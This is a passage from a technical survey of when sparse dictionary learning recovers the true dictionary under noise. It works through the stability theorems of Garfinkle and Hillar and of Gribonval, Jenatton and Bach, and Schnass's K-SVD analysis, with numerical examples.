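They prove that the error of the first version is at most (4d/κ)‖x‖₁, where κ ≤ 1 measures how close the atoms of A are to being linearly dependent, much like a smallest singular value. The bound is still proportional to the l1 norm, so the selector does not remove the worst case. For a code with 40 nonzero coefficients, all equal to 1, the bound is at least 160d, which is less than the code's l2 norm only if d is below about 0.04.

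Rosenbaum and Tsybakov tested the second version on 500 Gaussian atoms in 100 dimensions. They capped every dictionary entry at 0.9 in absolute value, which by a rough calculation leaves a cosine of about 0.94 between true and assumed atoms. With five active atoms, the lasso selected 98 atoms on average, and the Dantzig selector, a related l1 method, selected 81. The matrix uncertainty selector with d = 0.1 selected exactly the five active atoms in 95 of 100 runs.

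With ten active atoms and the same d, it found the right support in only 14 runs, and its average squared error was 1.39, compared with 0.72 for the lasso. Setting d = 0.01 cut the squared error to 0.31 but selected about 32 atoms. The results therefore depend heavily on d, and the theorem is little help in choosing it here, because the cutoff changes some entries by more than 3 and the theorem would need a d far larger than any they used. They chose d by looking for where the number of selected atoms levels off.

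Sparse total least squares, which Zhu, Leus and Giannakis (2010) introduced in *Sparsity-Cognizant Total Least-Squares for Perturbed Compressive Sampling*, corrects the dictionary and the signal together. It looks for the smallest changes to B and y that make the equation exact, with an l1 penalty on the code. For a given code, the best correction shifts each atom along the residual in proportion to its coefficient. Substituting this correction leaves a problem in x alone, which is to minimise

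‖y − Bx‖² / (1 + ‖x‖²) + λ‖x‖₁.

The denominator corresponds to uncorrelated errors. If all entries of the dictionary and the signal have independent errors of equal variance, each entry of y − Bx at the true code has variance proportional to 1 + ‖x‖². The method therefore allows for noise that grows with the code's l2 norm, rather than with its l1 norm as in the matrix uncertainty selector.

Zhu and colleagues prove that their estimate is the most probable one if the errors are independent and Gaussian, the coefficients follow a Laplace distribution and A has a suitable prior distribution. But the problem is not convex, so an algorithm may stop at a local minimum. Errors that all point the same way, like those in the mirror-image dictionary, also violate the independence assumption.

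### When the code changes smoothly with the dictionary

A slight change in the dictionary can make the lasso code a fixed signal with entirely different atoms. Suppose two atoms both equal the signal, which has length 1. If we tilt the second atom away by a tiny angle, the lasso puts the whole coefficient, 1 − λ, on the first. If we tilt the first instead, the lasso puts the whole coefficient on the second.

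Mehta and Gray (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding*, give conditions that exclude such jumps. An atom can be active only if its inner product with the residual reaches λ in absolute value. They require that all but s atoms stay below λ by a margin τ, and that every group of s atoms has a squared smallest singular value of at least μ in both dictionaries. If the spectral norm of A − B (the most it can stretch any vector) is at most ε, and ε ≤ τ²λ/43, then the two codes differ by at most

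3ε√s / (λμ),

and the atoms with a margin remain inactive. The s atoms may include a few inactive ones, so one borderline atom doesn't invalidate the result.

With λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, the permitted change is only about 0.000006. Signals and atoms have length at most 1 here, so λ must be below 1 for any atom to be active, and τ cannot exceed λ. The permitted change is therefore always below 1/43, or about 0.023, which is too small to allow atoms that are 0.32 apart.

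A second theorem by Mehta and Gray guarantees that the support stays the same if every active coefficient exceeds τ and every inactive atom has the margin. The permitted change is proportional to τ instead of τ². For λ = 0.1, τ = 0.05, s = 40 and μ = 0.8, it is about 0.0001, which is still far too small to cover atoms that match at cosine 0.95. Both theorems give sufficient conditions, so a code without a margin may still change smoothly.

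### Random errors and systematic errors

The cosine between true and learned atoms does not determine the error in the code. In the earlier example, 40 atoms are active with coefficient 1 in 768 dimensions. Suppose these true atoms are perpendicular and B contains them in pairs, with each pair rotated by 18 degrees within its own plane. Every atom still has cosine 0.95 with its counterpart. But the rotated pairs span the same space as the true ones, so B reproduces the signal exactly, with coefficients of 1.26 and 0.64 in each pair instead of 1 and 1.

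The table compares this case with the two earlier ones. In each case the least-squares fit uses the correct 40 positions.

| Atom errors, all at cosine 0.95 | Extra noise | Error in the code | Reconstruction error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random directions | 2.0 | 0.55 | 1.9 |
| Pairs rotated in their own plane | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Mirror images | 12.6 | 6.4 | 8.9 |

Random errors in the dictionary mostly add to the reconstruction error, where we can see them. Rotation leaves the reconstruction perfect, so the whole error appears in the code. It can also change the support, since a signal made of one true atom then needs two, with coefficients of 0.95 and 0.31 in absolute value.

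The dictionary can also contain two atoms in place of one true atom. Suppose they lie on opposite sides of the true atom, each at cosine 0.95 to it. Reproducing the true atom exactly then requires both, each with a coefficient of 0.53. The off-grid sinusoid behaves similarly. *An analytical study of sparse recovery algorithms* finds that the two nearest grid atoms approximate it well and that their coefficients reveal its true frequency. When a true atom is split this way, both atoms match it well, but only one can be its counterpart. If B has the same number of atoms as A, some other true atom must share a counterpart or have none.

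Small-perturbation theory doesn't cover merged atoms, because it requires every true atom to have a close counterpart in B. If B replaces two perpendicular atoms with their average, rescaled to length 1, the merged atom is 0.77 away from each. A signal equal to either true atom gets the same coefficient, 0.71, so the code doesn't show which one was active. The residual, also 0.71 long, would reveal the problem. But if the two true atoms are always active together in equal amounts, the merged atom reproduces every signal exactly with one fewer coefficient, so neither the fit nor the sparsity reveals the merge.

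## When must every dictionary that fits noisy data be close to the true one?

As the merged atom illustrates, whether the data determine a dictionary depends on the codes as well as on the atoms.

Even if every pair of atoms occurs, the coefficients may vary too little. Take four perpendicular atoms a₁ to a₄ of length 1, and let each sample combine two of them with coefficients of 1 or −1. Now define four other atoms:

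b₁ = ½(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄), b₂ = ½(a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄),

b₃ = ½(a₁ − a₂ + a₃ − a₄), b₄ = ½(a₁ − a₂ − a₃ + a₄).

The sample a₁ + a₂ equals b₁ + b₂, and a₁ − a₂ equals b₃ + b₄. Every other sum or difference of two a's, with any choice of signs, also equals a signed sum of two b's. Both dictionaries therefore reproduce all the data exactly with two coefficients of ±1 per sample, yet every b is 60 degrees from every a, up to sign. *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (2018) proves that two incoherent dictionaries can differ this much and still produce identical data, even when every pair of atoms occurs fairly often.

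Garfinkle and Hillar exclude such cases by requiring many different codes on each support. Their theorem gives explicit error bounds for every dictionary that fits the data.

### The theorem

Let A have m atoms of length 1. The theorem uses a list of supports that all occur in the data, each containing k atoms. Each atom must belong to the same number r of these supports and be the only atom that all r share. The atoms in the union of any two supports on the list must be linearly independent.

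One suitable list consists of every run of k neighbours when the atoms are arranged in a circle, which gives r = k. With four atoms and k = 2, the supports are {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 1}, and atom 1 is the only atom in both {4, 1} and {1, 2}. If m = k², another suitable list consists of the rows and columns of a square grid of the atoms. Each atom is then the only one in both its row and its column, and r = 2.

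Every support on the list needs more than (k − 1)·C(m, k) codes, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the m atoms. Any k codes on the same support must be linearly independent. For k = 2, this means no two of them are multiples of each other.

Now suppose that B also has m atoms and that each sample has a k-sparse code x̂ᵢ with ‖Axᵢ − Bx̂ᵢ‖ ≤ ε. Setting ε = 2η covers every dictionary that fits the noisy samples to within η. The theorem supplies a constant C₁ that depends on A, the list of supports and the codes. If

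C₁ε < √((1 − M)/2),

where M is the mutual coherence of A, then the atoms of B can be reordered and rescaled so that each is within C₁ε of the corresponding atom of A. B has to meet no condition apart from its size, so its atoms may even be linearly dependent.

The bound on the codes also requires A to satisfy the spark condition. Let λ be the smallest singular value of any 2k atoms of A, divided by √(2k). (If 2k exceeds m, use all m atoms and divide by √m.) If C₁ε < λ, then with the same reordering and the matching rescaling,

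‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖₁ ≤ ε(1 + C₁‖xᵢ‖₁) / (λ − C₁ε).

The numerator combines the misfit ε with the extra noise from using the wrong dictionary, which is at most C₁ε‖xᵢ‖₁. The denominator is needed because B may shrink sparse vectors more than A does.

### One active atom per sample

The proof starts with k = 1, assuming that each sample is a single atom with coefficient 1. Every atom of A is then within ε of a multiple of some atom of B. The only possible problem is that two atoms of A could be close to multiples of the same atom of B.

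In that case, both would lie within ε of a single line. The best such line bisects the angle between them, and its distance from each is √((1 − M)/2), where M is their inner product. If ε is smaller than this distance, no such line exists, so every atom of A has its own atom in B, at a distance of at most ε. Here C₁ is 1, and neither the condition on ε nor the bound can be improved.

### Matching subspaces

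When k is larger, the proof first compares subspaces, as Hillar and Sommer had done for noiseless data. Consider the samples on one support S. B codes each of them with one of C(m, k) possible supports. Since there are more than (k − 1)·C(m, k) samples, at least k of them must use the same support T in B. (This is the pigeonhole principle.)

These k signals are linearly independent, so they span the subspace of S (all linear combinations of its atoms). Without noise, they also lie in the subspace of T, which has dimension at most k, so the two subspaces are equal.

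With noise, the subspaces are only close. Let s be the smallest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the k signals. Any vector y in the subspace of S is a combination of these signals, with a coefficient vector c of length at most ‖y‖/s. The same combination of their reconstructions lies in the subspace of T. It differs from y by at most ε‖c‖₁, which is at most ε√k‖c‖. So

distance from y to the subspace of T ≤ (√k·ε/s)·‖y‖.

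The factor √k allows for k reconstruction errors that all point the same way.

### From subspaces to single atoms

Without noise, Hillar and Sommer could intersect equal subspaces until only single atoms were left. Their induction used all C(m, k) supports. Garfinkle and Hillar use only the supports on the list, but because they allow noise, they have to show that nearly equal subspaces have nearly equal intersections.

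Suppose an atom u of B, scaled to length 1, belongs to the r supports in B that match the r supports containing a certain atom of A. Then u is close to each of the r corresponding subspaces of A. These subspaces intersect only in the line spanned by that atom of A, so it remains to show that u is close to this line.

The proof uses alternating projections, a method that finds a point in the intersection of several subspaces by projecting onto each of them in turn. Let d be the distance from u to the intersection. One round of projections moves u by at most the sum of its distances to the subspaces, and leaves it within ξd of its nearest point in the intersection. Here ξ < 1 is a number computed from the angles between the subspaces. Hence d is at most the sum plus ξd, which gives

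d ≤ (sum of the distances to the subspaces) / (1 − ξ).

If two planes share a line and meet at an angle θ, ξ is cos θ, which is 0 when they are perpendicular. Two planes can meet at 5 degrees when they share one atom and their other atoms are nearly parallel. A vector may then be 23 times as far from the shared line as from either plane.

The last step is to show that every atom of B has exactly one partner. Any r + 1 supports on the list have no atom in common, so their subspaces in A share only the zero vector. If ε is small enough, an atom of B can't be close to all r + 1 subspaces, because its distance to the zero vector is 1. So each atom of B belongs to at most r matched supports. The supports contain mr memberships in total (m atoms, r each), so each of the m atoms of B belongs to exactly r of them. Those r supports must match the r supports of a single atom of A, and no two atoms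 of B can have the same partner.

### The constant for four atoms

Putting these steps together gives

C₁ = (r + 1)√k / ((1 − ξ)s),

where s is now the smallest singular value of any k signals on the same support, and ξ is the largest value for any group of r or r + 1 subspaces. The published formula takes ξ only over groups of r + 1, on the grounds that adding a subspace never lowers it. This isn't always true. Two lines 5 degrees apart have ξ = 0.996, but adding a third line perpendicular to both reduces it to 0. The proof uses groups of both sizes, so taking the maximum over both repairs the formula.

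Suppose A is the identity matrix with m = 4, k = 2, and the codes have length 1. Arrange the four atoms in a circle and let the supports be the four pairs of neighbours. Every pair of subspaces is then as perpendicular as possible, so ξ = 0 and r + 1 = 3. Four atoms form C(4, 2) = 6 pairs, so each plane needs seven code directions.

Seven lines through the origin of a plane divide 180 degrees into seven angles, so two of the lines are at most π/7, or about 26 degrees, apart. A matrix whose columns are two unit vectors at that angle has a smallest singular value of about 0.315. C₁ is therefore at least 3√2/0.315, or about 13.5, with equality when the seven directions are evenly spaced. The theorem then requires ε to be below about 0.052, so it covers only dictionaries that fit the noisy samples to within 2.6 percent of the signal's length.

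At ε = 0.01, the atoms of B are within 0.135 of the true ones, an angle of about 8 degrees. For a code with two equal entries and an l1 norm of 1.41, the code bound allows an l1 error of 0.55. The bound becomes vacuous for this code at about ε = 0.018.

The theorem assumes exactly k-sparse codes, so ε has to include whatever a code's tail contributes to the signal. If the tail contributes 1 percent of each signal's squared length, it contributes 10 percent of the length, which is almost twice the largest ε that the theorem allows with four atoms.

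With 100 atoms and k = 2, each plane needs 4,951 directions, so at least two of them are within π/4,951 radians of each other. This makes C₁ at least about 9,500.

For larger k, a similar argument shows how C₁ must grow. Fix k − 2 signals on a support and project the others onto the plane perpendicular to them. The crowded plane contains two projections at a very small angle, so those two signals and the fixed ones are nearly dependent. If no signal is longer than 1, it follows that

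C₁ ≥ (r + 1)√k·((k − 1)·C(m, k) − k + 3)/π.

The table gives lower bounds on C₁ for supports arranged in a circle and signals of length at most 1. The k = 2 entries use the exact angle and perpendicular atoms, and the k = 3 entries use the general formula.

| Atoms m | Active atoms k | Codes per support | C₁ at least | Largest ε allowed, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2 | 7 | 13.5 | 0.052 |
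| 20 | 2 | 191 | 365 | 0.0019 |
| 20 | 3 | 2,281 | 5,030 | 0.00014 |
| 100 | 2 | 4,951 | 9,460 | 0.000075 |

### How much of this is slack?

Garfinkle (2020), in *A Tale of Two Dictionary Learning Problems*, reports that peer reviewers worried about the size of C₁. He replies that s is a standard quantity in compressed sensing and has reasonable values for many random dictionaries and codes. But here s depends on thousands of signals that all lie in the same k-dimensional subspace, so some groups of k signals will be nearly dependent even when the codes are random.

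Garfinkle also computed the other part of the constant, (r + 1)/(1 − ξ), for random dictionaries of 16 to 144 atoms. Each dictionary had a third more atoms than dimensions, and the supports came from a square grid. The distribution of this quantity became more concentrated as the dictionaries grew, and Garfinkle conjectures that this trend continues. If so, that would control the angles between subspaces, but it wouldn't help with the crowded codes.

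Much of the crowding penalty may come from the proof method. The proof needs only one group of k signals that share a support in B, but we don't know which group that will be, so we calculate C₁ from the worst one. In the four-atom example with evenly spaced directions, the closest pair gives C₁ = 13.5, but if the two signals that share a support are the farthest apart, at 77 degrees, the constant drops to 4.8.

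The formula even gives a worse constant as samples are added. With 61 evenly spaced directions in each plane, C₁ is about 117. But at least 11 of the 61 must share a support in B, and two of those 11 are at least 29 degrees apart. Using that pair in the proof lowers the constant to 11.8. Applying the original theorem to a well-chosen subset of the samples also avoids the increase, because a dictionary that fits all the samples fits the subset. With 100 atoms, larger samples help much less, because the largest group guaranteed to share a support is still only about 1/4,950 of the codes.

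The step from subspaces to atoms also uses a loose bound. For two planes 5 degrees apart, the true factor is 23, but the general bound gives 526. For perpendicular planes, the true factor is √2, the general bound gives 2, and C₁ uses 3.

The constant cannot be below 1. If the first two of the four perpendicular atoms are rotated by an angle φ within their own plane, both atoms are off by sin φ, but no signal is off by more than that. At 45 degrees, the atoms are off by 0.71, while every signal of length 1 on the four supports has a 2-sparse code that misses it by at most 0.58. The true limit on ε for keeping the atom error below 0.71 is therefore between 0.052 and 0.58, and the true constant is between 1 and 13.5. Garfinkle and Hillar describe the linear dependence on ε as essentially optimal, so any large improvement has to come from the constant.

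### How many samples are enough?

With the supports arranged in a circle, the theorem needs

N = m(k − 1)·C(m, k) + m

samples. This is 28 for the four-atom example and 495,100 for 100 atoms with k = 2. If k is fixed, N grows as a power of m, but it grows exponentially if k is a fixed fraction of m.

For 20 atoms used three at a time, the theorem requires 45,620 samples. Hillar and Sommer's deterministic theorem, which assumes no noise, requires k·C(m, k)² samples, or about 3.9 million. Their version with randomly drawn codes requires only 4,560. It succeeds with probability one because the coincidences that would make it fail have probability zero. With noise, near-coincidences matter too.

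The data also need far fewer distinct supports than in the earlier theorems. Hillar and Sommer use all 1,140 sets of three atoms, whereas Garfinkle and Hillar need only 20 neighbouring triples. They consider this reduction important in practice because real data are unlikely to contain every possible combination of atoms.

In one case, the required number of codes per support cannot be lowered. Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, study noiseless data and dictionaries with no more atoms than dimensions. With k = 2, two different dictionaries of three atoms in three dimensions can both fit the same nine samples exactly. Each plane spanned by two atoms of the first dictionary generally meets the three planes of the second in three lines. Placing one sample on each of the nine lines puts three samples in every plane of both dictionaries. Garfinkle and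 Hillar's theorem requires four samples in every plane, one more than in this example.

Cohen and Gillis extend this construction to any number of atoms m, with k = m − 1. Their version puts m(m − 2) codes on each support. This equals (k − 1)·C(m, k), so the theorem would fail if it required one code fewer per support.

Sparser codes may need far fewer samples. Cohen and Gillis prove that on the order of m³/(m − k)² samples are enough in their noiseless setting, if the samples are well spread among the subspaces spanned by m − 1 atoms. If a fixed fraction of the coefficients is zero, this number grows only linearly with m. They leave noise and overcomplete dictionaries to future work.

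The pigeonhole count is wasteful partly because it treats each support separately, without using the fact that B must also fit the samples on all the other supports. B can fit C(m, 2) directions in one plane without containing the plane. For example, if its atoms are p₁ + w, …, pₘ + w, where the vectors pᵢ lie in the plane and w does not, then the difference of any two atoms lies in the plane.

Garfinkle and Hillar report that, in simulations with small lists of supports, the probability of success approaches one once N exceeds a small fraction of the value given by the formula. Garfinkle's published curves come from counting, not from training dictionaries. They show the probability that, for every support, at least k of its codes share a support in B, assuming all ways of dividing the codes among B's supports are equally likely. With four atoms, using five codes per support instead of the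 formula's seven succeeds with probability 0.91.

If each code instead picked its support in B independently at random, the probability would be 0.68. With 100 atoms and k = 2, using 350 codes per support instead of 4,951 succeeds more than 99 percent of the time under either assumption. But a dictionary fitted to the data need not divide the codes at random, so these probabilities don't directly apply to learned dictionaries.

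Garfinkle and Hillar also prove that if the dictionary entries and the active coefficients come from continuous distributions, the representation is stable with probability one. This requires enough codes for each support in a suitable list and at least 2k dimensions (or m, if that is smaller). The tolerated ε can still be extremely small.

### Too many atoms, or dependent ones

In practice, we rarely know the true number of atoms. Suppose B has m′ atoms, with m′ at least m, and that each support on the list has more than (k − 1)·C(m′, k) codes. As long as m′(r − 1) < mr, the theorem still guarantees that at least

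m − (r − 1)(m′ − m)

atoms of A have a close counterpart in B. It also bounds the error in the coefficients of those atoms if they satisfy the spark condition among themselves and ε is small enough.

Each surplus atom therefore lowers the number of guaranteed atoms by r − 1. If A has 100 atoms and r = 2, a dictionary with 110 atoms must contain at least 90 of them. If r = 10, five surplus atoms reduce the guarantee to 55, and 12 eliminate it. The guarantee shrinks much more slowly for lists with a small r, such as the rows and columns of a grid. If B has fewer than m atoms, it can't fit the data to within the allowed ε.

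The atoms of A can be recoverable even when A fails the full spark condition. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with five perpendicular atoms e₁ to e₅ and a sixth atom v = e₁ + e₃ + e₅. With k = 2, the spark condition fails because e₁ + e₃ = v − e₅. But if the six atoms are arranged in order around a circle and only neighbouring pairs occur as supports in the data, no two of these pairs together contain atoms 1, 3, 5 and 6. The dictionary theorem, which allows atoms of any length, therefore still applies.

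In this example, the data determine the whole dictionary but leave the active atoms of some samples ambiguous. A sample v − e₅ comes from the neighbouring atoms 5 and 6, but atoms 1 and 3 reproduce it equally well.

### Minimising the total number of active atoms

The theorem so far requires k to be known and every code in B to be k-sparse. A more common formulation minimises the total number of nonzero coefficients over all samples, with each sample fitted to within η. Some codes may then have more than k nonzero entries if others have fewer.

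Garfinkle and Hillar show that the same bounds hold for every solution of this problem, if each support on the list has more than

(k − 1)·(C(m′, k) + h·k·C(m′, k − 1))

codes, where h is the number of supports on the list. For the four-atom example this means 39 codes per support, or 156 samples instead of 28.

The true codes fit the data with at most k nonzero entries each, so the best solution averages at most k per sample. The number of codes with more than k entries is therefore at most k times the number with fewer than k. There can't be many codes with fewer than k entries. If too many of them used the same small support in B, k of them would come from one support in A, and a subspace with fewer than k dimensions would have to lie close to one with k. Enough codes with at most k entries therefore remain after removing the larger ones, and the first theorem applies to them.

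### Using the theorem on a learned dictionary

We can also use the theorem to test a dictionary without knowing the true one. If B fits the samples to within η, we can treat B and its codes as the originals. Any other dictionary that fits equally well then reproduces the signals Bx̂ᵢ to within 2η. If B and its codes meet the theorem's conditions, every such dictionary, including the true one, has atoms close to those of B.

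This test is hard in general, like checking a restricted isometry constant, because it involves the smallest singular values over all groups of k signals and all groups of 2k atoms. That search takes polynomial time if k is fixed, but the number of groups of subspaces to check for ξ still grows exponentially unless r is also fixed.

Nelson and colleagues prove a similar result with conditions that are easier to estimate from data. They consider two SAEs that each reconstruct almost every activation with a small error. Both dictionaries must satisfy the restricted isometry inequality on the union of any two supports that occur together in a random pair of activations. For each atom, the supports of a random pair must also have a positive probability of sharing only that atom. Under these conditions and one on the variety of the codes, the two dictionaries and their codes are close up to order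 and sign. The differences go to zero with the reconstruction error if everything else stays fixed.

Nelson and colleagues' theorem assumes unlimited data and restricts both dictionaries, while Garfinkle and Hillar restrict only A and use a finite sample. Both proofs need k independent codes that share a support in the first dictionary and also share one in the second. The original version of Nelson and colleagues' theorem guaranteed such codes only for the first dictionary. They found the gap after the paper was accepted, while formalising the proof in the proof assistant Lean with help from OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra. The revised condition requires the codes on each support to fill some region of positive volume with at least a minimum density. Any sizeable subset of these codes then contains k independent ones, whichever supports they have in the second dictionary.

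### Open questions

Garfinkle and Hillar prove only that their conditions are sufficient. They don't know how many samples are necessary in general, which lists of supports are necessary, or how large an error a guarantee could tolerate. Garfinkle shows that the list need not be perfectly regular. Even if only the most frequent atoms have the property that the supports containing each one share no other atom, the theorem can still guarantee recovery of some of them. Garfinkle also asks whether a number of samples polynomial in both m and k could be enough with high probability.

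The theorem allows for the worst possible noise on every sample. Garfinkle and Hillar expect random noise to do much less damage, especially in high dimensions, but their proof doesn't cover that case. Garfinkle also proves one small result on finding a dictionary efficiently. If the samples are noiseless and use one atom each, minimising the total l1 norm of the codes recovers the dictionary, provided B has the right number of atoms and all have length 1.

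Some related problems lack even a basic noise bound. *Identifiability in Two-Layer Sparse Matrix Factorization* (2021) studies when a matrix has only one factorisation into two sparse factors and leaves stability to future work. Its method fills in missing entries of rank-one matrices from the known ones, and noise can make this step unstable.

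## How do random noise, outliers and imperfect sparsity affect the dictionary that training finds?

Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem covers every dictionary that fits the samples, under the worst possible noise. Training is a narrower problem because it lowers one objective, averaged over many samples, and ends at one dictionary. If the codes and noise are random, their effects on different samples can cancel, which can't be assumed in the worst case. But most results that rely on this randomness show only that a good solution exists near the true dictionary, and don't rule out bad solutions elsewhere.

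### A local minimum near the true dictionary

Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*, study the most common objective for dictionary learning. It is the lasso cost of each sample, averaged over the data:

F(B) = average over samples y of min over x of ½‖y − Bx‖² + λ‖x‖₁,

where the atoms of B have length 1.

In their model, each sample uses k atoms chosen uniformly at random. The active coefficients have equal variance and magnitude at least x_min. They are uncorrelated, as are their signs, but they need not be independent. Each code has norm at most L. The noise is white (it has the same variance in every direction), is uncorrelated with the coefficients, and has norm at most η.

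The theorem's main condition on A is that its cumulative coherence μₖ is at most 1/4, where μₖ is the largest possible sum of the absolute inner products between one atom and k others. Since μₖ is at most kM, a mutual coherence of M = 0.05 allows k = 5. The sparsity k must also be at most m/(16(‖A‖ + 1)²), where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. For perpendicular atoms, this limit is m/64.

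Let r be a distance between dictionaries, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors of all atoms. With unlimited samples and λ ≤ x_min/4, F has a local minimum within r of A whenever

cλ/E|x| < r and η + 3.5·L·r < λ(1 − 2μₖ).

Here E|x| is the average magnitude of an active coefficient, and

c = 24κ²(‖A‖ + 1)(k/m)G,

where G is the square root of the summed squares of all inner products between different atoms. The factor κ² is (E|x|)² divided by the mean squared coefficient, so it is 1 if all magnitudes are equal and smaller if they vary.

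Suppose there are 256 perpendicular atoms, so c is 0, and four are active at a time, each with coefficient 1 or −1. If λ = 0.25 and the noise has length 0.1, which is 5 percent of the signal's length, both inequalities hold for every r below 0.021. The local minimum is therefore exactly at A, despite the noise.

### Why the minimum survives the noise

The proof compares A with all dictionaries at distance exactly r from it. If F is larger at all of them than at A, then F must have a local minimum less than r from A, because F is continuous. *Local stability and robustness of sparse dictionary learning* (Jenatton, Gribonval and Bach, 2012) states this step as a separate proposition. The step doesn't require derivatives of F or knowledge of where the minimum is.

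Suppose for now that the lasso finds the correct support and signs for every sample, even with a slightly wrong dictionary. The loss for each sample then has an explicit formula that is easy to average. Noise affects this loss through the part of the noise that the k active atoms can fit. White noise has the same expected energy in every k-dimensional subspace, so on average it changes the loss by the same amount for every dictionary. The terms that multiply noise by coefficients average to zero. Noise therefore raises F by a constant near A and leaves its slope unchanged.

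The l1 penalty does tilt it. Suppose two atoms in a plane are 60 degrees apart and always active together, with coefficients of 1 or −1 and random signs. The absolute coefficients add up to 2 in every sample. If we spread the atoms to 80 degrees, they reproduce the same signals with an average sum of only 1.91, so a small penalty favours the wrong dictionary. In a larger dictionary, each atom also appears in samples without the other, and there a displaced atom leaves a misfit. The misfit grows as r² and the saving only as λr, so they balance at a distance proportional to λ. Gribonval and colleagues prove that F at distance r exceeds F at A by at least

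(E(x²)/8)·(k/m)·r·(r − cλ/E|x|).

This explains the lower limit on r. The upper limit comes from assuming that the lasso finds the right support. The measurement noise and the extra noise from the wrong dictionary must together stay below λ, or false atoms could enter the support, and λ must stay well below x_min, or true atoms could drop out. Jenatton and colleagues note that moving the dictionary by r raises its coherence by at most 3r, so dictionaries close to A still have low coherence.

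Noise therefore affects the result indirectly, by requiring λ to exceed η. Without noise, λ can shrink towards zero and the minimum approaches A, but with noise, if the atoms are not perpendicular, the guaranteed distance between the minimum and A cannot fall below a multiple of the noise, however many samples there are. Since λ is at most x_min/4, the noise vector also has to be shorter than a quarter of the smallest active coefficient.

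The two inequalities are also hard to satisfy together. For two orthonormal bases with the lowest possible coherence, 1/√n, and ten active coefficients of equal magnitude, no r satisfies both unless the signals have more than about 20 million dimensions. Asymptotically, for such a pair of bases, the theorem covers k up to the order of m^(1/3) if the coefficients are equal, and up to √m if a few of them hold most of the energy. The theorem also requires that m grow no faster than n².

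The result covers only a very small region. In the example with 256 perpendicular atoms, its radius r was at most 0.021 for the whole dictionary, so an average atom could be off by only about 0.001. Outside the region, the lasso may pick other supports and the formula for the training objective no longer applies. Gribonval and colleagues see this as a limitation of their proof, and suggest that a different analysis could cover a much larger region, whose radius doesn't shrink with λ. That radius could not exceed 2, because swapping two atoms, with their signs changed if necessary, gives an equally good dictionary at a distance of at most 2. The theorem also doesn't cover how training could reach the region.

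### How many samples, and how many outliers?

With finite data, the average cost fluctuates. The dictionary has nm entries, so the fluctuations shrink roughly as √(nm/N). They have to stay below the increase in F away from A, which is proportional to 1/m for codes of a given length, because each atom appears in only a fraction k/m of the samples. Together these give, up to a constant,

N ≈ n·m³

samples in the noiseless case. This number does not depend on the accuracy, because λ can shrink along with r. For image patches of 8 × 8 pixels and 256 atoms, a practical size that Gribonval and colleagues mention, n·m³ is about 1.1 billion. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions it is about 5 × 10¹³.

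With noise, the number of samples needed does depend on the desired accuracy. For perpendicular atoms, it is multiplied by (η/(Lr))², so halving the error requires four times as many samples.

The data may also contain outliers, samples that have nothing to do with A. An outlier y adds between 0 and ½‖y‖² to the total cost, whatever the dictionary. The simplest argument assumes that it adds the full amount at A and nothing at distance r. The ordinary samples must outweigh this difference, and their own preference for A is only of order r². For perpendicular atoms and unlimited ordinary samples, the condition is

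(total squared length of the outliers)/(number of ordinary samples) ≤ E‖x‖²·r²/(4m).

The tolerated energy is therefore proportional to the square of the target accuracy r. In the example with 256 perpendicular atoms, r = 0.02 allows about one outlier of ordinary length per 2.6 million samples, and r = 0.002 allows about one per 256 million.

A finer argument removes this dependence in one case. A small change in the dictionary can change an outlier's cost by at most r times the length of its code times the length of its residual. If the atoms span the whole space, the residual is at most proportional to λ, since no atom may have an inner product above λ with it. The outlier's effect is then proportional to λr. In the noiseless case, where λ can shrink in proportion to r, this is the same order as the preference of the ordinary samples, and the limit no longer depends on r. It applies to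 the summed lengths of the outliers, not to their energy. By the published constants, it allows at most about one outlier per 11 million samples in the same example. (The steps of the proof support an even lower limit.)

These limits are so low partly because the proof covers the worst case, in which every outlier pushes in the most harmful direction. Gribonval and colleagues call the robustness a side effect, since nobody designed the objective to resist outliers.

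### Codes with a tail

The model of Gribonval and colleagues has no tail of small entries. A tail with random signs behaves roughly like white noise if AAᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity, but that noise must then stay within the limit on η. In the third section's example, where 40 entries were 1 and 4,056 were 0.01, the tail adds noise of length about 0.64, but the theorem allows less than 0.25.

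*On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* (Schnass, 2013) includes the tail in its model. K-SVD, a widely used algorithm, alternates between coding the samples and updating the atoms one by one. Its objective is the total squared misfit when each sample may use at most k atoms. In Schnass's simplest model, every code contains the same magnitudes c₁ ≥ c₂ ≥ … ≥ cₘ in random order with random signs, and all of them may be nonzero. The dictionary must be a tight frame, meaning that AAᵀ is (m/n) times the identity.

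With unlimited samples, A is then a local minimum if, for every ordering and choice of signs of the coefficients, the atoms with the k largest coefficients fit the signal better than any other k atoms by a fixed margin. This remains true under bounded white noise if the margin is large enough relative to the noise. As before, the reason is that in a tight frame, a tail with random signs has the same expected energy in every k-dimensional subspace, so it doesn't make one dictionary fit better than another.

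A sufficient condition for the margin is that kM < 1/2 and

cₖ > ((1 − kM)/(1 − 2kM))·cₖ₊₁ + (4M/(1 − 2kM))·(cₖ₊₂ + … + cₘ).

The condition depends on the tail's l1 norm, as do the uniform bounds for a known dictionary. For example, with M = 0.05, k = 5, five entries equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0.01, the condition holds for up to 252 atoms. With 252 atoms, the tail contains 0.5 percent of the energy. The condition covers the worst choice of signs, where all tail atoms interfere in the same direction. Schnass expects that a much weaker condition, which allows the wrong atoms to be selected for a few samples, would still give stability.

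Some gap between cₖ and cₖ₊₁ is necessary, though. Suppose the true atoms are perpendicular, each sample contains two of them with coefficients of 1 or −1, and training uses k = 1. The two atoms in a sample fit it equally well, so the other atoms can fit every sample that contains the last atom without increasing the error. The last atom can then tilt towards the first and fit some of the samples that contain both better than either atom could alone, so A is not a local minimum.

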